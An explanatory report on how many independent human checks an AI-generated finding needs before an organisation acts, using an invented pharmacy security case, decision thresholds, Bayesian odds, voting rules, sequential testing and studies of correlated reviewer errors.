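# How many independent human checks an AI finding needs before anyone acts on it

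## What a human check on an AI finding is for

A finding is a claim by an AI system that someone might act on, such as that a piece of code has an exploitable flaw or that a scan shows a tumour. A check is a single examination that confirms or rejects a finding. A reviewer is a person who carries out a check, and a machine check is one carried out by a program. Organisations want human checks because false findings often read just like true ones, and acting on them can do harm. But reviewers are scarce. *Research with AI Agents* (2026), which discusses scientific and medical work, identifies verification as the current bottleneck, because ten minutes of AI-assisted literature search may yield 50 references that someone still has to read. So an organisation has to decide how many people must confirm a finding before it acts, and how independent those people must be of one another and of the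 model.

In an invented case, an AI model reports at seven one evening that a program thousands of websites use to resize pictures has a serious flaw, which lets anyone who uploads a specially built image run commands on the server. No patch exists yet. A pharmacy chain uses the program on the site where patients order repeat prescriptions and upload a photo of the old label, so its technical team must decide whether to shut the site down that night. The team requires three engineers to confirm any finding this serious. Three engineers read the report, follow its argument through the source code and agree that the flaw is there. By nine o'clock all three have signed the confirmation form and the site is offline.

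The choice is realistic. In October 2026 the FBI advised operators of websites that run on PHP to go offline if they could not update at once, McHugh and Burrows reported in *Rush is on to patch AI-discovered software vulnerability* (2026).

### Truth, meaning and action

The three engineers who signed off answered only the question of truth, which is whether the code contains the flaw that the model described. The shutdown also depends on a question of meaning (does the flaw put this pharmacy's site in danger?) and a question of action (is closing the site tonight the right response?). Nobody considered those two questions, and a fourth engineer reading the same code wouldn't have considered them either.

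Suppose the flaw sits in the part of the program that decodes an old image format, and the pharmacy built its copy without that part. Then the finding is true and the site is safe. Security teams meet this situation often enough to have a standard vocabulary for it. CISA's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2022), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, lists five reasons why a real flaw in a component can leave a product unaffected:

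- The product does not contain the component.
- The component is there, but the vulnerable code is not.
- The vulnerable code is there, but the product never runs it.
- An attacker cannot control what reaches the vulnerable code.
- A built-in protection blocks the attack.

One of the agency's examples is Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. Heartbleed did not affect applications that used OpenSSL only to generate random numbers, because they never called the faulty code.

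People also underestimate what a finding means. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, recounts that PHP bugs found in 2024 went unfixed because nobody could exploit them, until a team working with AI built the exploits. CISA's five reasons have a related limit, because the guidance doesn't cover attacks that chain a known flaw to future or unknown ones. A judgement about what a finding means can therefore become outdated even when the finding is still true.

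More readers of the source code would not have helped the pharmacy here. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, says that to catch a problem, the person overseeing the system must have access to the relevant cues and be able to notice them. Adding people makes it more likely that someone notices a cue only if they have access to it. The engineers did not have the pharmacy's own build configuration in front of them, and that configuration settles what the finding means.

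Whether to act on a real flaw depends on still other facts. CISA (2022), in its *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization Guide*, sorts vulnerabilities into four responses, from "Track" (fix it in the normal update cycle) through "Track*" and "Attend" to "Act" (fix it as soon as possible, with the organisation's leadership involved). Suppose a flaw gives an attacker total control and attackers can exploit it automatically. The guide places it under "Track" if there is no sign of exploitation, no public method of attack and little at stake, but under "Act" if attackers are already using it and the stakes are medium or high.

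US federal agencies now work under a binding rule of this kind. In Directive 26-04, CISA (2026) bases urgency on how exposed a system is, whether attackers are known to exploit the flaw, whether they can automate the attack and how much control it gives them. Deadlines range from three days, with a forensic search for intruders, to deferral until the system's next major upgrade, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*. Neither scheme determines whether the pharmacy should close its site. There may be a less disruptive remedy, such as switching off only photo uploads, but nobody has a reason to propose it if the form covers only whether the flaw exists.

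Medicine separates the same questions for genetic tests. Palomaki, McClain and Haddow introduce the ACCE scheme, which is named for analytic validity, clinical validity, clinical utility, and ethical, legal and social implications. Analytic validity concerns whether the test detects the gene variant, clinical validity whether the variant is associated with the disease, and clinical utility whether taking the test leaves patients better off. The glossary of the National Academies' *An Evidence Framework for Genetic Testing* (2017) warns that accuracy in detecting the target does not imply clinical significance. Running the same sample three times does not show whether the variant makes anyone ill.

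### False acceptance and false rejection

A reviewer judging only whether a finding is true can still confirm a false finding (a false acceptance) or reject a true one (a false rejection). At the pharmacy, a false acceptance needlessly cuts patients off from their prescriptions, and a false rejection leaves a security hole open to anyone who finds it.

A rule that reduces one of these errors usually increases the other. If the team won't confirm a flaw until someone has built a working attack, few false findings will get through, but the team will also reject real flaws that are hard to exploit. Requiring all three engineers to agree has a similar effect, because one mistaken doubter can block a true finding. If any one of the three can confirm a finding, the team will reject fewer real flaws but let more false findings through.

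*Beyond fabrication* (2026) tested whether numbers in papers written by AI research agents could be traced to the experimental runs that supposedly produced them. A conservative automated checker certified 23% of the claims in a held-out sample, with a precision above 90%, so few of the claims it certified were untraceable. But most of the claims it could not certify were also traceable. Treating those claims as false would have discarded much sound work, and the study recommends sending them to human reviewers instead.

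Signal detection theory, a framework from the psychology of perception, separates two things that a single accuracy figure combines: sensitivity, the ability to tell true from false, and the criterion, the amount of evidence a person demands before saying yes. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) applies the theory to decisions made with AI support, and Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to human oversight in general. A stricter criterion means accepting fewer false findings but rejecting more true ones, and a looser criterion does the reverse, so only greater sensitivity reduces both errors. Changing the pharmacy's rule from "any one of three" to "all three" moves the criterion without changing the evidence.

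### What a confirmation is worth

How much to trust a confirmation also depends on the base rate, the share of unchecked findings that are true. The table shows the results at three base rates when a hypothetical reviewer checks 100 findings, confirming nine out of ten true ones and one out of ten false ones.

| True findings among 100 | True, confirmed | True, rejected (false rejection) | False, confirmed (false acceptance) | False, rejected | Share of confirmed findings that are true |
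|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 81 | 9 | 1 | 9 | 99% |
| 50 | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 90% |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 9 | 81 | 50% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row. When 90 of the 100 findings are true, a confirmed finding is almost certainly true, and the larger worry is the nine real flaws that the reviewer rejected. When only ten are true, a confirmed finding is as likely to be false as true.

The same problem arises in detecting computer break-ins. Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for a detection system, because real intrusions are so rare among the events it monitors. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that responding to every alarm is expensive but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless, and it proposes building a waiting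 time into the response. A pharmacy with an unfixed security flaw in its website may not have time to wait, but the same arithmetic applies. Even if the team knows its reviewers are 90% accurate, it can't tell how much to trust a confirmation until it also knows how often this model is right about flaws of this kind.

Suppose the team does know, and puts the chance that the flaw is real at 50%. Whether that is enough to close the site depends on the action threshold, the probability of being true above which acting on a finding is better than not acting. Say a break-in would cost ten times as much as a night offline, and closing the site would certainly prevent it. If a real flaw brings a one-in-five chance of a break-in tonight, leaving the site up costs, on average, as much as two nights offline when the flaw is real and nothing when it is not. Closing the site costs one night either way,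 so the action threshold is 50%, exactly the team's estimate. If the chance of a break-in tonight is only one in twenty, staying up costs an average of half a night offline even when the flaw is certainly real. Closing the site would then be a mistake, however many engineers had confirmed the flaw.

### Repetition, a second method and authorisation

A sign-off form tends to record every signature the same way, though the people signing may have done different jobs. An engineer who reads the report and the code after two colleagues have read them is repeating their check, while one who builds the malicious image and uploads it to a copy of the pharmacy's site is using a different method. Repetition catches slips, such as a line that a tired reader skipped. The trial upload can expose a mistake in the reasoning that every careful reader would accept. Because it runs on the pharmacy's own build,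 it also helps show what the finding means for the pharmacy, as well as whether it is true. But a failed attack may only show that the engineer lacked the skill to make it work.

In *Beyond fabrication*, a single AI judge gave stable verdicts when it repeatedly assessed the integrity of the same submissions, but a second judge passed twice as many. Someone who had only repeated the original check would have mistaken its consistency for reliability. Adding the second judge didn't settle which pass rate was right, but it showed that the rate depended heavily on the judge. The paper suggests adding a judge from a different vendor, or a deterministic check, where feasible.

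A person's judgement can differ sharply from a machine's. *One note in three* (2026), an audit of AI tools that write up medical consultations, cites a vendor's preprint in which unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes, while an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. Some of the extra errors may be false alarms. Still, with a gap that wide, a check by one more unaided clinician may not be the best use of the next hour.

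Authorising an action adds no evidence about the flaw. The pharmacy's operations director, who orders the shutdown, weighs missed prescriptions against stolen records and answers for the result. The director doesn't need to know about image formats. Similarly, in CISA's guide, internal groups typically meet to decide the overall response to an "Act" vulnerability and then carry it out. Problems arise when people count an authorisation as a check, because the director then trusts the engineers to have considered the consequences, and the engineers trust the director to have asked whether the site is exposed.

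### What it means for errors to be independent

Two reviewers make independent errors if each is no more likely to misjudge a case when the other has misjudged it.

Working separately does not guarantee that reviewers' errors are independent. Two engineers who never speak can still read the same persuasive report, have the same training and make a mistake at the same step. In the bottom row of the table, nine false findings got past the reviewer. A second reviewer of equal skill would wrongly confirm about one of those nine if the two reviewers' errors were independent, and all nine if both were misled by exactly the same things. In both cases, the form for a false finding that gets through would have two signatures.

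Reviewers also need independence from the model. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026), a framework for checking AI-produced research, warns that when every tool misreads a claim in the same way, the claim will look free of problems, and only a person who knows what was meant will notice the error. But a person who starts from the model's answer may go along with it. In *One note in three*, two human raters who checked samples of the automated audit's results rejected one item in 46. The audit may have been that good, but the paper says its data cannot rule out that the raters deferred to it. One remedy is to collect the human judgement separately and then combine it with the model's, which *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports improves accuracy.

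### When another check earns its cost

In a paper on automated decision-making, the European Data Protection Supervisor counts human oversight as effective only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes (EDPS, 2025). For a single decision, that means a check has to be able to change what the organisation does. Suppose the pharmacy's action threshold is still 50%. When 90 findings in 100 are true, a finding that one reviewer has confirmed is 99% likely to be true. If a second, independent reviewer of the same skill then rejected it, the figure would fall only to about 90%, and the team would still close the site, so the second check could not change the decision. When ten in 100 are true, the first confirmation raises the figure only to 50%, and the second check determines whether the team closes the site.

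Reviewers also have to divide their time among everything the model produces, so a third reading of one finding leaves less time to check the others. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) models a verifier who can check only a fixed number of the claims in a document, and shows that passing the check becomes weaker evidence about the whole document as the number of claims grows. If a document contains ten claims and one is false, a reviewer who checks five at random has an even chance of examining the false one. If it contains 100 claims and one is false, the chance is one in twenty.

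The pharmacy's best use of that hour was probably to spend ten minutes with whoever knew how the site's copy of the program had been built. An organisation that acts on AI findings has to decide each time whether one more check is worth the time, and whether a different kind of check would do more than another person.

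## How many checks are enough if reviewers err independently

If reviewers err independently, an organisation can calculate how many of them must confirm a finding before it acts. It needs to know what it loses by acting on a false finding, what it gains by acting on a true one, what share of the model's findings are true, and how often a reviewer confirms a true finding and how often a false one. Real reviewers often err on the same cases, so the calculated number is a minimum.

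### The action threshold

Let p be the probability that a finding is true. Compared with doing nothing, acting on a true finding brings a gain B and acting on a false one brings a loss L. Acting is better on average when pB is greater than (1 − p)L, which rearranges to

p > L / (L + B).

The right-hand side is the action threshold. With the one-in-five chance of a break-in assumed earlier, L and B at the pharmacy are both one night offline, so the threshold is 50%. If a real flaw made a break-in certain, closing would mean one night offline instead of ten, so B would be nine nights and the threshold would fall to 10%. The threshold is 99% for an action that does 99 times as much harm if the finding is false as it does good if the finding is true. An example is wiping a server that holds the only copy of some records.

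The formula comes from medicine. In 1975 Pauker and Kassirer asked how probable a disease must be before a doctor should treat it, if no further test is available. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write Pauker and Kassirer's answer as 1/(1 + B/H), where H is the net harm of treating a healthy patient. This is the same formula with H in place of L. They also warn against double counting, which can happen when doctors define a disease by the event that treatment should prevent, such as a new blood clot. B already includes the chance of an attack, so the pharmacy would count that chance twice if it also lowered its estimate of the probability that the flaw is real because an attack tonight seems unlikely.

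### What each confirmation adds

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that a finding is true divided by the probability that it is false. Suppose a reviewer confirms a share s of true findings and a share f of false ones. Then each confirmation multiplies the odds by s/f, and after k confirmations

new odds = old odds × (s/f)^k.

This requires reviewers' errors to be independent among the true findings and, separately, among the false ones.

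Suppose that 70% of a model's findings are true, and that a reviewer confirms 90% of true findings and 20% of false ones. The odds that a finding is true start at 70 to 30, or 2.33, and each confirmation multiplies them by 4.5. The table follows 1,000 findings through three reviewers. A finding goes to the next reviewer only if the previous one confirmed it.

| Confirmations, all unanimous | True findings left | False findings left | Odds | Probability of being true |
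|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 700 | 300 | 2.33 | 70% |
| One | 630 | 60 | 10.5 | 91.3% |
| Two | 567 | 12 | 47.3 | 97.9% |
| Three | 510 | 2.4 | 212.6 | 99.5% |

A 99% threshold means odds of 99 to 1. Two confirmations give odds well below that and three give odds well above it, so the organisation needs three checks. But only 73% of the true findings survive all three (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), and the organisation loses the other 190. The third check alone discards 57 true findings to remove about ten false ones. This is worthwhile if acting on a false finding does 99 times as much harm as acting on a true one does good, but not if the harm and the good are equal.

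The number of checks needed depends on the inputs. If only half of the model's findings were true, a finding confirmed three times would have a 98.9% chance of being true, just under the threshold. If the reviewer confirmed 30% of false findings instead of 20%, that chance would be 98.4%. Either change would require a fourth check. With a reviewer who confirmed only 5% of false findings, two checks would be enough, and 81% of the true findings would survive. Finding reviewers who confirm fewer false findings can therefore help more than adding another check.

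### Unanimity, majority and "any one confirms"

Unanimity is one of several ways to combine three verdicts. The next table compares three voting rules, using the same 1,000 findings and reviewers.

| Rule | True findings accepted (of 700) | False findings accepted (of 300) | Share of accepted findings that are true | Best if the action threshold is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one confirms | 699 | 146 | 82.7% | 0.5% to 14% |
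| Majority | 680 | 31 | 95.6% | 14% to 86% |
| Unanimity | 510 | 2 | 99.5% | 86% to 99.5% |

The last column also treats rejections as evidence. A rejection multiplies the odds that a finding is true by (1 − s)/(1 − f), which here is 0.1/0.8, or one eighth. A finding that two reviewers confirm and one rejects has an 86% chance of being true, while one that a single reviewer confirms and two reject has a 14% chance. If the threshold is 50%, the team should act on the first finding but not the second, as it would under majority voting.

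Majority voting also makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single reviewer, who would accept 630 true findings and 60 false ones. But a finding accepted by majority can have either an 86% or a 99.5% chance of being true, depending on how the reviewers voted, so the form should record the votes as well as the outcome.

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, work out the general case for organisations that approve projects. If each of n members approves a project with probability p, the chance that at least k approve is the sum, from j = k to n, of

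C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j),

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j members from n. Applying this once to good projects and once to bad ones gives the two error rates for any voting rule. The best k is larger when the projects on offer are worse, and it grows with the committee, but more slowly than the committee does. Majority rule is best in the special case where members make both errors equally often and a project picked at random is worth nothing on average.

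They also compare a committee, whose members all review every project, with a hierarchy, in which each level sees only what the level below approved. A hierarchy accepts the same projects as a committee that must be unanimous, but with fewer reviews. In the 70/90/20 example, passing only approved findings from one reviewer to the next takes about 2,270 checks per 1,000 findings instead of 3,000. However, Sah and Stiglitz expect delays to be longest in hierarchies.

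### Condorcet's jury theorem

The best-known argument for adding reviewers is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), it assumes that each voter has the same probability of being right, above one half and independently of the others. Under those assumptions, the chance that the majority is right rises as the odd number of voters grows, and it approaches certainty. The reviewers in the example are right about 87% of the 1,000 findings. The majority among three such reviewers would be right about 95% of them, and the majority among five about 98%.

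Overall accuracy is not enough, however, because a reviewer can judge true findings well and false ones badly. Suppose reviewers confirm 90% of true findings but also 60% of false ones. If 70% of findings are true, each reviewer is right 75% of the time, which seems to satisfy Condorcet's condition. Yet the majority of a very large panel would confirm nearly every finding, true or false, so the panel's accuracy would approach 70%, worse than a single reviewer's. The encyclopedia describes a version of the theorem that avoids this by requiring voters to be right more often than not in each state of the world (in a trial, both when the defendant is guilty and when the defendant is innocent).

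Another remedy is to change the share of votes required to confirm a finding. *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems* (Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues, 2019) shows that a group can reduce both false confirmations and missed true findings if this share lies between the rate at which individuals confirm false cases and the rate at which they confirm true ones. Here those rates are 60% and 90%. A panel of 100 that required 75 confirmations would be right almost every time, since a true finding would get about 90 and a false one about 60.

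The assumption of equal skill also matters. If one reviewer is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 79% of the time, because the two weaker reviewers can outvote the better one. Bayes' rule avoids this problem by giving each verdict its own multiplier, so a weak reviewer's vote moves the odds only a little.

Even under good conditions, the gains from adding reviewers shrink. *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* pooled radiologists' judgements and found that larger groups caught more true cases and raised fewer false alarms, but the improvement levelled off at groups of around nine.

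### Stopping when the evidence is sufficient

A panel of fixed size spends as much time on an obvious finding as on a doubtful one. During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald devised an alternative in which the investigator first chooses how much risk of each kind of mistake to accept, then collects cases until the evidence is strong enough to decide (*Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, 1945).

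In the 70/90/20 example, the team could recalculate the probability after every check, act once it reaches 99%, and drop the finding once it falls to 5%. *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification* (2026), which studies how to choose the next language model to query, shows that limits on the probability are equivalent to limits on a running total of log-likelihood ratios. The total starts at 0.85, the natural logarithm of the initial odds. Each confirmation adds 1.50 and each rejection subtracts 2.08. The team acts once the total reaches 4.60 and drops the finding once it falls to −2.94.

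The team can act on a finding after three straight confirmations and drop it after two straight rejections. If one of the first three reviewers rejects the finding, the team needs four confirmations in all before acting. Most findings need no more than three checks, but about 9% need more than five because reviewers disagree.

The team makes about 3.6 checks per finding on average and accepts 98.7% of true findings and 1.2% of false ones, or about 691 true and four false out of the 1,000. Requiring three unanimous confirmations would find only 510 of the true ones. A panel of fixed size would need eight reviewers, five of whom must confirm, to do at least as well on both errors. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential analysis* describes the same kind of saving, a considerable reduction in the average number of observations with Wald's test. However, the workload is unpredictable, and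 about 2% of findings are still undecided after eight checks.

It is valid to decide whether to ask another reviewer after seeing what the last one concluded. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a paper on evaluating language models, explains that a Bayesian conclusion depends only on the starting probability and the evidence, so it holds whatever rule is used to stop collecting evidence. The paper adds that the conclusion may fail if the evaluator chooses test items in response to earlier results, or if the model changes partway through.

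The team has to count every verdict, including rejections. Suppose it asks colleagues until three have confirmed the finding and records only the confirmations. If reviewers confirm one in five false findings, the team would need to ask 15 people on average to get three confirmations of a false finding.

### What the next check is worth

A further check has value only if its result could change the decision. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* applies this principle to medical tests. In a later form of Pauker and Kassirer's model, which *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* dates to 1980, a doctor neither tests nor treats if the probability of disease is below a lower limit, and treats without testing if it is above an upper limit.

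For the pharmacy, with its 50% threshold and reviewers like those in the example, the limits are 18% and 89% even if checks are free. A finding that starts below 18% would stay below 50% after one confirmation, and one that starts above 89% would stay above 50% after one rejection.

Between the limits, the value of a check is the loss it is expected to prevent. If the team would act without the check, that value is

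P(false and rejected) × L − P(true and rejected) × B.

If the team would not act without it, the value is

P(true and confirmed) × B − P(false and confirmed) × L.

Suppose a night offline costs the pharmacy $20,000, so that L and B are both $20,000, and the flaw has a 70% chance of being real. Without a check, the team would close the site. One check has a 24% chance of preventing a needless closure (0.3 × 0.8) and a 7% chance of preventing a useful one (0.7 × 0.1), so it is worth 17% of $20,000, or $3,400, which is far more than an engineer's hour costs.

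The value of a second check depends on the first result. After a rejection, the probability is 23% and another check is worth about $970. After a confirmation, the probability is 91%, which is above the upper limit, so one more check on its own is worth nothing. But two more rejections would lower the probability to 14% and keep the site open. If the team can ask a third reviewer when the second one rejects, the pair of checks is worth about $930, and the team would usually pay for only one of them. Valuing checks one at a time can therefore end a review too early.

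Delay reduces these values. Suppose both stakes shrink evenly over a ten-hour night. If the site stays up during the check, an hour-long check is worth about $2,260 instead of $3,400, and a three-hour check is worth nothing. The team would do better to close the site at once, check while it is down and reopen if the reviewer rejects the finding. An hour-long check is then worth about $3,060.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) weighs the time spent checking AI drafts against the time lost to missed errors. Suppose a checker takes five minutes on average to find an error that is there, fixing it takes ten minutes, and missing it loses 600 minutes later. Checking then saves time only if more than 0.85% of drafts contain an error, which is 5/(600 − 10). In this model, as long as the AI's error rate is above that level, a worker who knows the rate and checks for the best length of time lets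 through 0.85% of drafts with an error. A better AI therefore makes the work faster but no more accurate, until its error rate falls below 0.85% and checking is no longer worthwhile.

Underestimating the AI's error rate wastes more time than overestimating it. With the same five-minute figure, a worker who thinks the AI errs a tenth as often as it does can lose 33.5 minutes per draft, including time lost later, while one who thinks it errs ten times as often as it does loses about seven.

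### Findings that arrive in thousands

A team that can't put three reviewers on each of 10,000 findings can check a random sample and estimate how many of the rest are false. If a share q of all findings are false, the chance that n randomly chosen ones are all true is (1 − q)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for q gives approximately 3/n. So if a team checks n findings and none is false, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is no higher than about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule, for n above 30, to surgeons who report operations without complications. If a team finds no errors in a sample of 300, the limit is about 1%, or 100 false findings among the 10,000.

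Lijo calculates that someone must check 352 drafts and find no errors to show with 95% confidence that an AI's error rate is below his 0.85% break-even point. If the sample contains any errors, it must be larger. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) tested a staged procedure that accepts some outputs after a single run, requires five consistent runs for others and otherwise defers. With 300 calibration cases, the procedure could certify a target of 95% correct on two sets of acute patients. When the target rose to 98%, the rate of full deferral reached 85.5% on one set and 88.5% on the other.

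The 3/n rule assumes that the sampled findings are independent and that the reviewers recognise every false one. In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, Kwon (2026) found no errors in 178 claims from an AI code-review system, for which the rule would give an upper limit of 1.7% on the error rate. But the claims came from repeated runs on only eight cases, and Kwon declined to give such a limit. If reviewers notice only 80% of false findings, a sample in which they find no errors supports a limit of 3.75/n at best.

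Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using a 95% upper limit instead of an estimate in a decision calculation, out of caution, can backfire. If every error rate was equally plausible beforehand, a sample of 300 with no errors gives an expected error rate of about 0.33%, while the upper limit is about 1%. A team with a 99.5% action threshold would act if it used the expected rate but not if it used the limit. The expected rate also depends on the starting assumption, which they advise basing on whatever information is available.

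Wald's method can reduce the work when the only question is whether a batch meets a standard. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends it so that each item can go to an AI judge, to a human, or to the AI first and then to a human if the AI's report leaves enough doubt. In the paper's simulations, this cost up to 39% less than using only humans or only AI, whichever was cheaper. The method treats the human's answer as correct.

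Samples should include rejected findings as well as accepted ones, because accepted findings don't show how many true ones were rejected. In the 70/90/20 example, requiring a finding to pass all three checks rejects 487 findings, 190 (39%) of them true. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) works through a similar case in which three AI reviewers nominate 200 of 1,000 papers and human experts accept 120 of them. If the AI reviewers tend to favour the same papers, they missed at least 150 acceptable ones. Auditing 192 of the 800 papers they did not nominate should turn up at least 36 of those.

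A sample can't show whether a particular unchecked finding is true. A clean sample of 300 gives every other finding in the batch the same high starting probability of being true, including the false ones. It also says little about rare kinds of finding. If 20 of the 10,000 findings concern the pharmacy's login system, a random sample of 300 has a 54% chance of containing none of them. The model may be much worse at judging login code than at everything else. The team can check those 20 one by one.

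## Why reviewers fail on the same cases

The calculations so far assumed that reviewers err independently. But some false findings are more convincing than others, and that alone is enough to make reviewers fail on the same cases.

Suppose half of a model's false findings are crude and fool 10% of reviewers, while the other half are subtle and fool 30%. A reviewer picked at random then confirms 20% of false findings. Two such reviewers both confirm 5%, the average of 1% for the crude findings and 9% for the subtle ones. If their errors were independent across all false findings, the figure would be 4% (0.2 × 0.2). It is higher, even though the reviewers are independent on any single finding, because a finding that fooled the first reviewer is probably subtle and so more likely to fool the second.

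### Eckhardt and Lee's model

Software engineers worked this out in the 1980s while studying N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the output that most of the programs agree on. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, start from the difficulty of each input x, written θ(x). This is the share of all the programmers who might have done the job whose programs would fail on x. For reviewers, x is a false finding and θ(x) is the share of reviewers who would confirm it. The chance that two randomly chosen reviewers both confirm a randomly chosen false finding is the average of θ², which equals

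(average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is the result when errors are independent. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every case is equally hard. In the example above it is 0.01, which accounts for the missing 1%.

Even when reviewers rarely make errors, those errors may all fall on the same few cases. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give an invented example of a program with five possible inputs. Every version of the program handles the most common input, which makes up 99% of use, but the chance that a version fails on each of the other four ranges from 10% to 70%. On average, a version fails on 0.58% of uses. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together about three times in 100,000 uses, but in the example they do so 370 times.

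Larger panels have the same problem. Eckhardt and Lee considered programs that fail twice in 10,000 uses on average, with a spread of difficulty that they thought realistic. A majority vote would need five versions to fail less than once in a billion uses if failures were independent, but under their model it needs 17. In another of their examples, seven versions do better than any larger number. This can happen when most programmers would get certain inputs wrong. On those inputs, Condorcet's theorem works in reverse, and adding versions makes a wrong majority more likely.

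### Reviewers who use different methods

If two reviewers use different methods, A and B, each method has its own difficulty function, and the chance that both reviewers fail is

(average of θA) × (average of θB) + covariance of θA and θB.

The covariance is positive if cases that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) showed that deliberately different methods can therefore, in theory, fail together less often than independent methods would.

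An experiment with human checkers suggests that this can happen in practice. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) used data from students who looked for faults in two simulated railway signalling programs, each with eight planted faults. Twenty-seven students read the code and 36 tested what the program did. The two groups found different faults difficult. Only 15% of the code readers missed one particular fault, but 94% of the testers did. Another fault was missed by 81% of the code readers and 28% of the testers.

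| Pair of checkers | Faults that both would miss | If errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Two code readers | 24.4% | 18.1% |
| Two testers | 30.6% | 23.3% |
| One of each | 18.9% | 20.6% |

The middle column is estimated from the share of students who missed each fault, because nobody worked in pairs. On their own, testers missed 48% of faults, compared with 43% for readers. Even so, a reader would gain more from pairing with a tester than with another reader. This held for both programs, although the covariance was negative in only one.

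Littlewood and colleagues also prove a more general result. If two checks by method A would miss as many faults as two checks by method B, then one check by each will miss fewer, as long as the methods differ in what they find difficult. This holds even if the covariance isn't negative. If the two methods are about equally good in the pharmacy's case, the result favours the engineer who uploads a malicious image over another engineer who reads the code.

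### Measuring how often reviewers fail together

The coincident-failure ratio is the rate at which two parties fail together, divided by the rate expected if their errors were independent. A ratio above 1 means they fail together more often than independent errors would produce, and below 1 means less often. The ratio is 1.25 in the example of crude and subtle findings, about 1.3 for two code readers in the railway experiment and about 0.9 for a reader and a tester.

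To estimate the ratio, a team needs cases whose answers it already knows. It could plant 200 false findings in a larger set that includes true ones, and have two reviewers judge the whole set separately. If each reviewer confirms 40 of the planted findings and their errors are independent, about eight of those findings should be confirmed by both (40 × 40/200). If 15 are confirmed by both, the ratio is 15/8, or about 1.9.

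People can come to share a model's errors in several ways, including by reading its answer first. A ratio from *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) can describe how much a reviewer shares them. Ghanem defines it for one system that writes software and another that checks it, as the checker's miss rate on the writer's own errors divided by its miss rate on errors planted from elsewhere. A reviewer who confirms 30% of the model's own false findings and 20% of planted ones has a ratio of 1.5. Ghanem recommends estimating the ratio separately for each class of flaw, because a checker may be independent of the model on memory errors but not on errors in access rules. He also recommends measuring it again whenever the model changes.

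The ratio's highest possible value depends on how often the reviewers fail. Two reviewers who each confirm 20% of false findings can't have a ratio above 5, while two who each confirm 1% could have a ratio of 100, so a ratio of 4 is close to the worst possible result for the first pair but not for the second. The planted errors also have to vary in difficulty as much as real ones do. If they are all easy to spot, the reviewers will seem independent, and the team will learn nothing about the subtle errors that both miss.

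### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson ran the best-known test of independence in the 1980s and reported it in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification, without discussing it with one another. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version first had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the outputs with those of a carefully tested reference program.

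Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If failures were independent, the programs' individual failure rates would imply about 126 such tests. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

Some of the shared mistakes were reasoning errors that a careful person could easily make. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot to check for 180. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not at the program's limited precision. Knight and Leveson did not think that ambiguities in the specification had caused any of the shared faults. Working at different universities did not prevent them, and neither did experience. The shared faults in the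 preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities, and the most experienced real-time programmer's version had several.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students disputed the result. They argued that the programming process had been casual, the task small and the testing inadequate, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also pointed to their own study at UCLA, in which the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

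Knight and Leveson argued in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the UCLA papers had not tested for independence. Counting identical faults is not enough, because programs with different faults can still fail on the same input. Their own programs also had lower failure rates than the programs in the UCLA experiments that reported failure rates. A later NASA study of 20 programs from four universities, in which one of the critics took part, also found that failures were not independent. The critics reasonably suggested that a stricter process would remove the correlation between failures, but they had no controlled experiment to support this.

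Redundancy can still help on either side's account. In Knight and Leveson's data, the average failure rate fell from 0.0007 for a single program to 0.00004 for three programs voting by majority, about 18 times lower. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been about 0.000001. Littlewood and colleagues note in their review that these are averages, and that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

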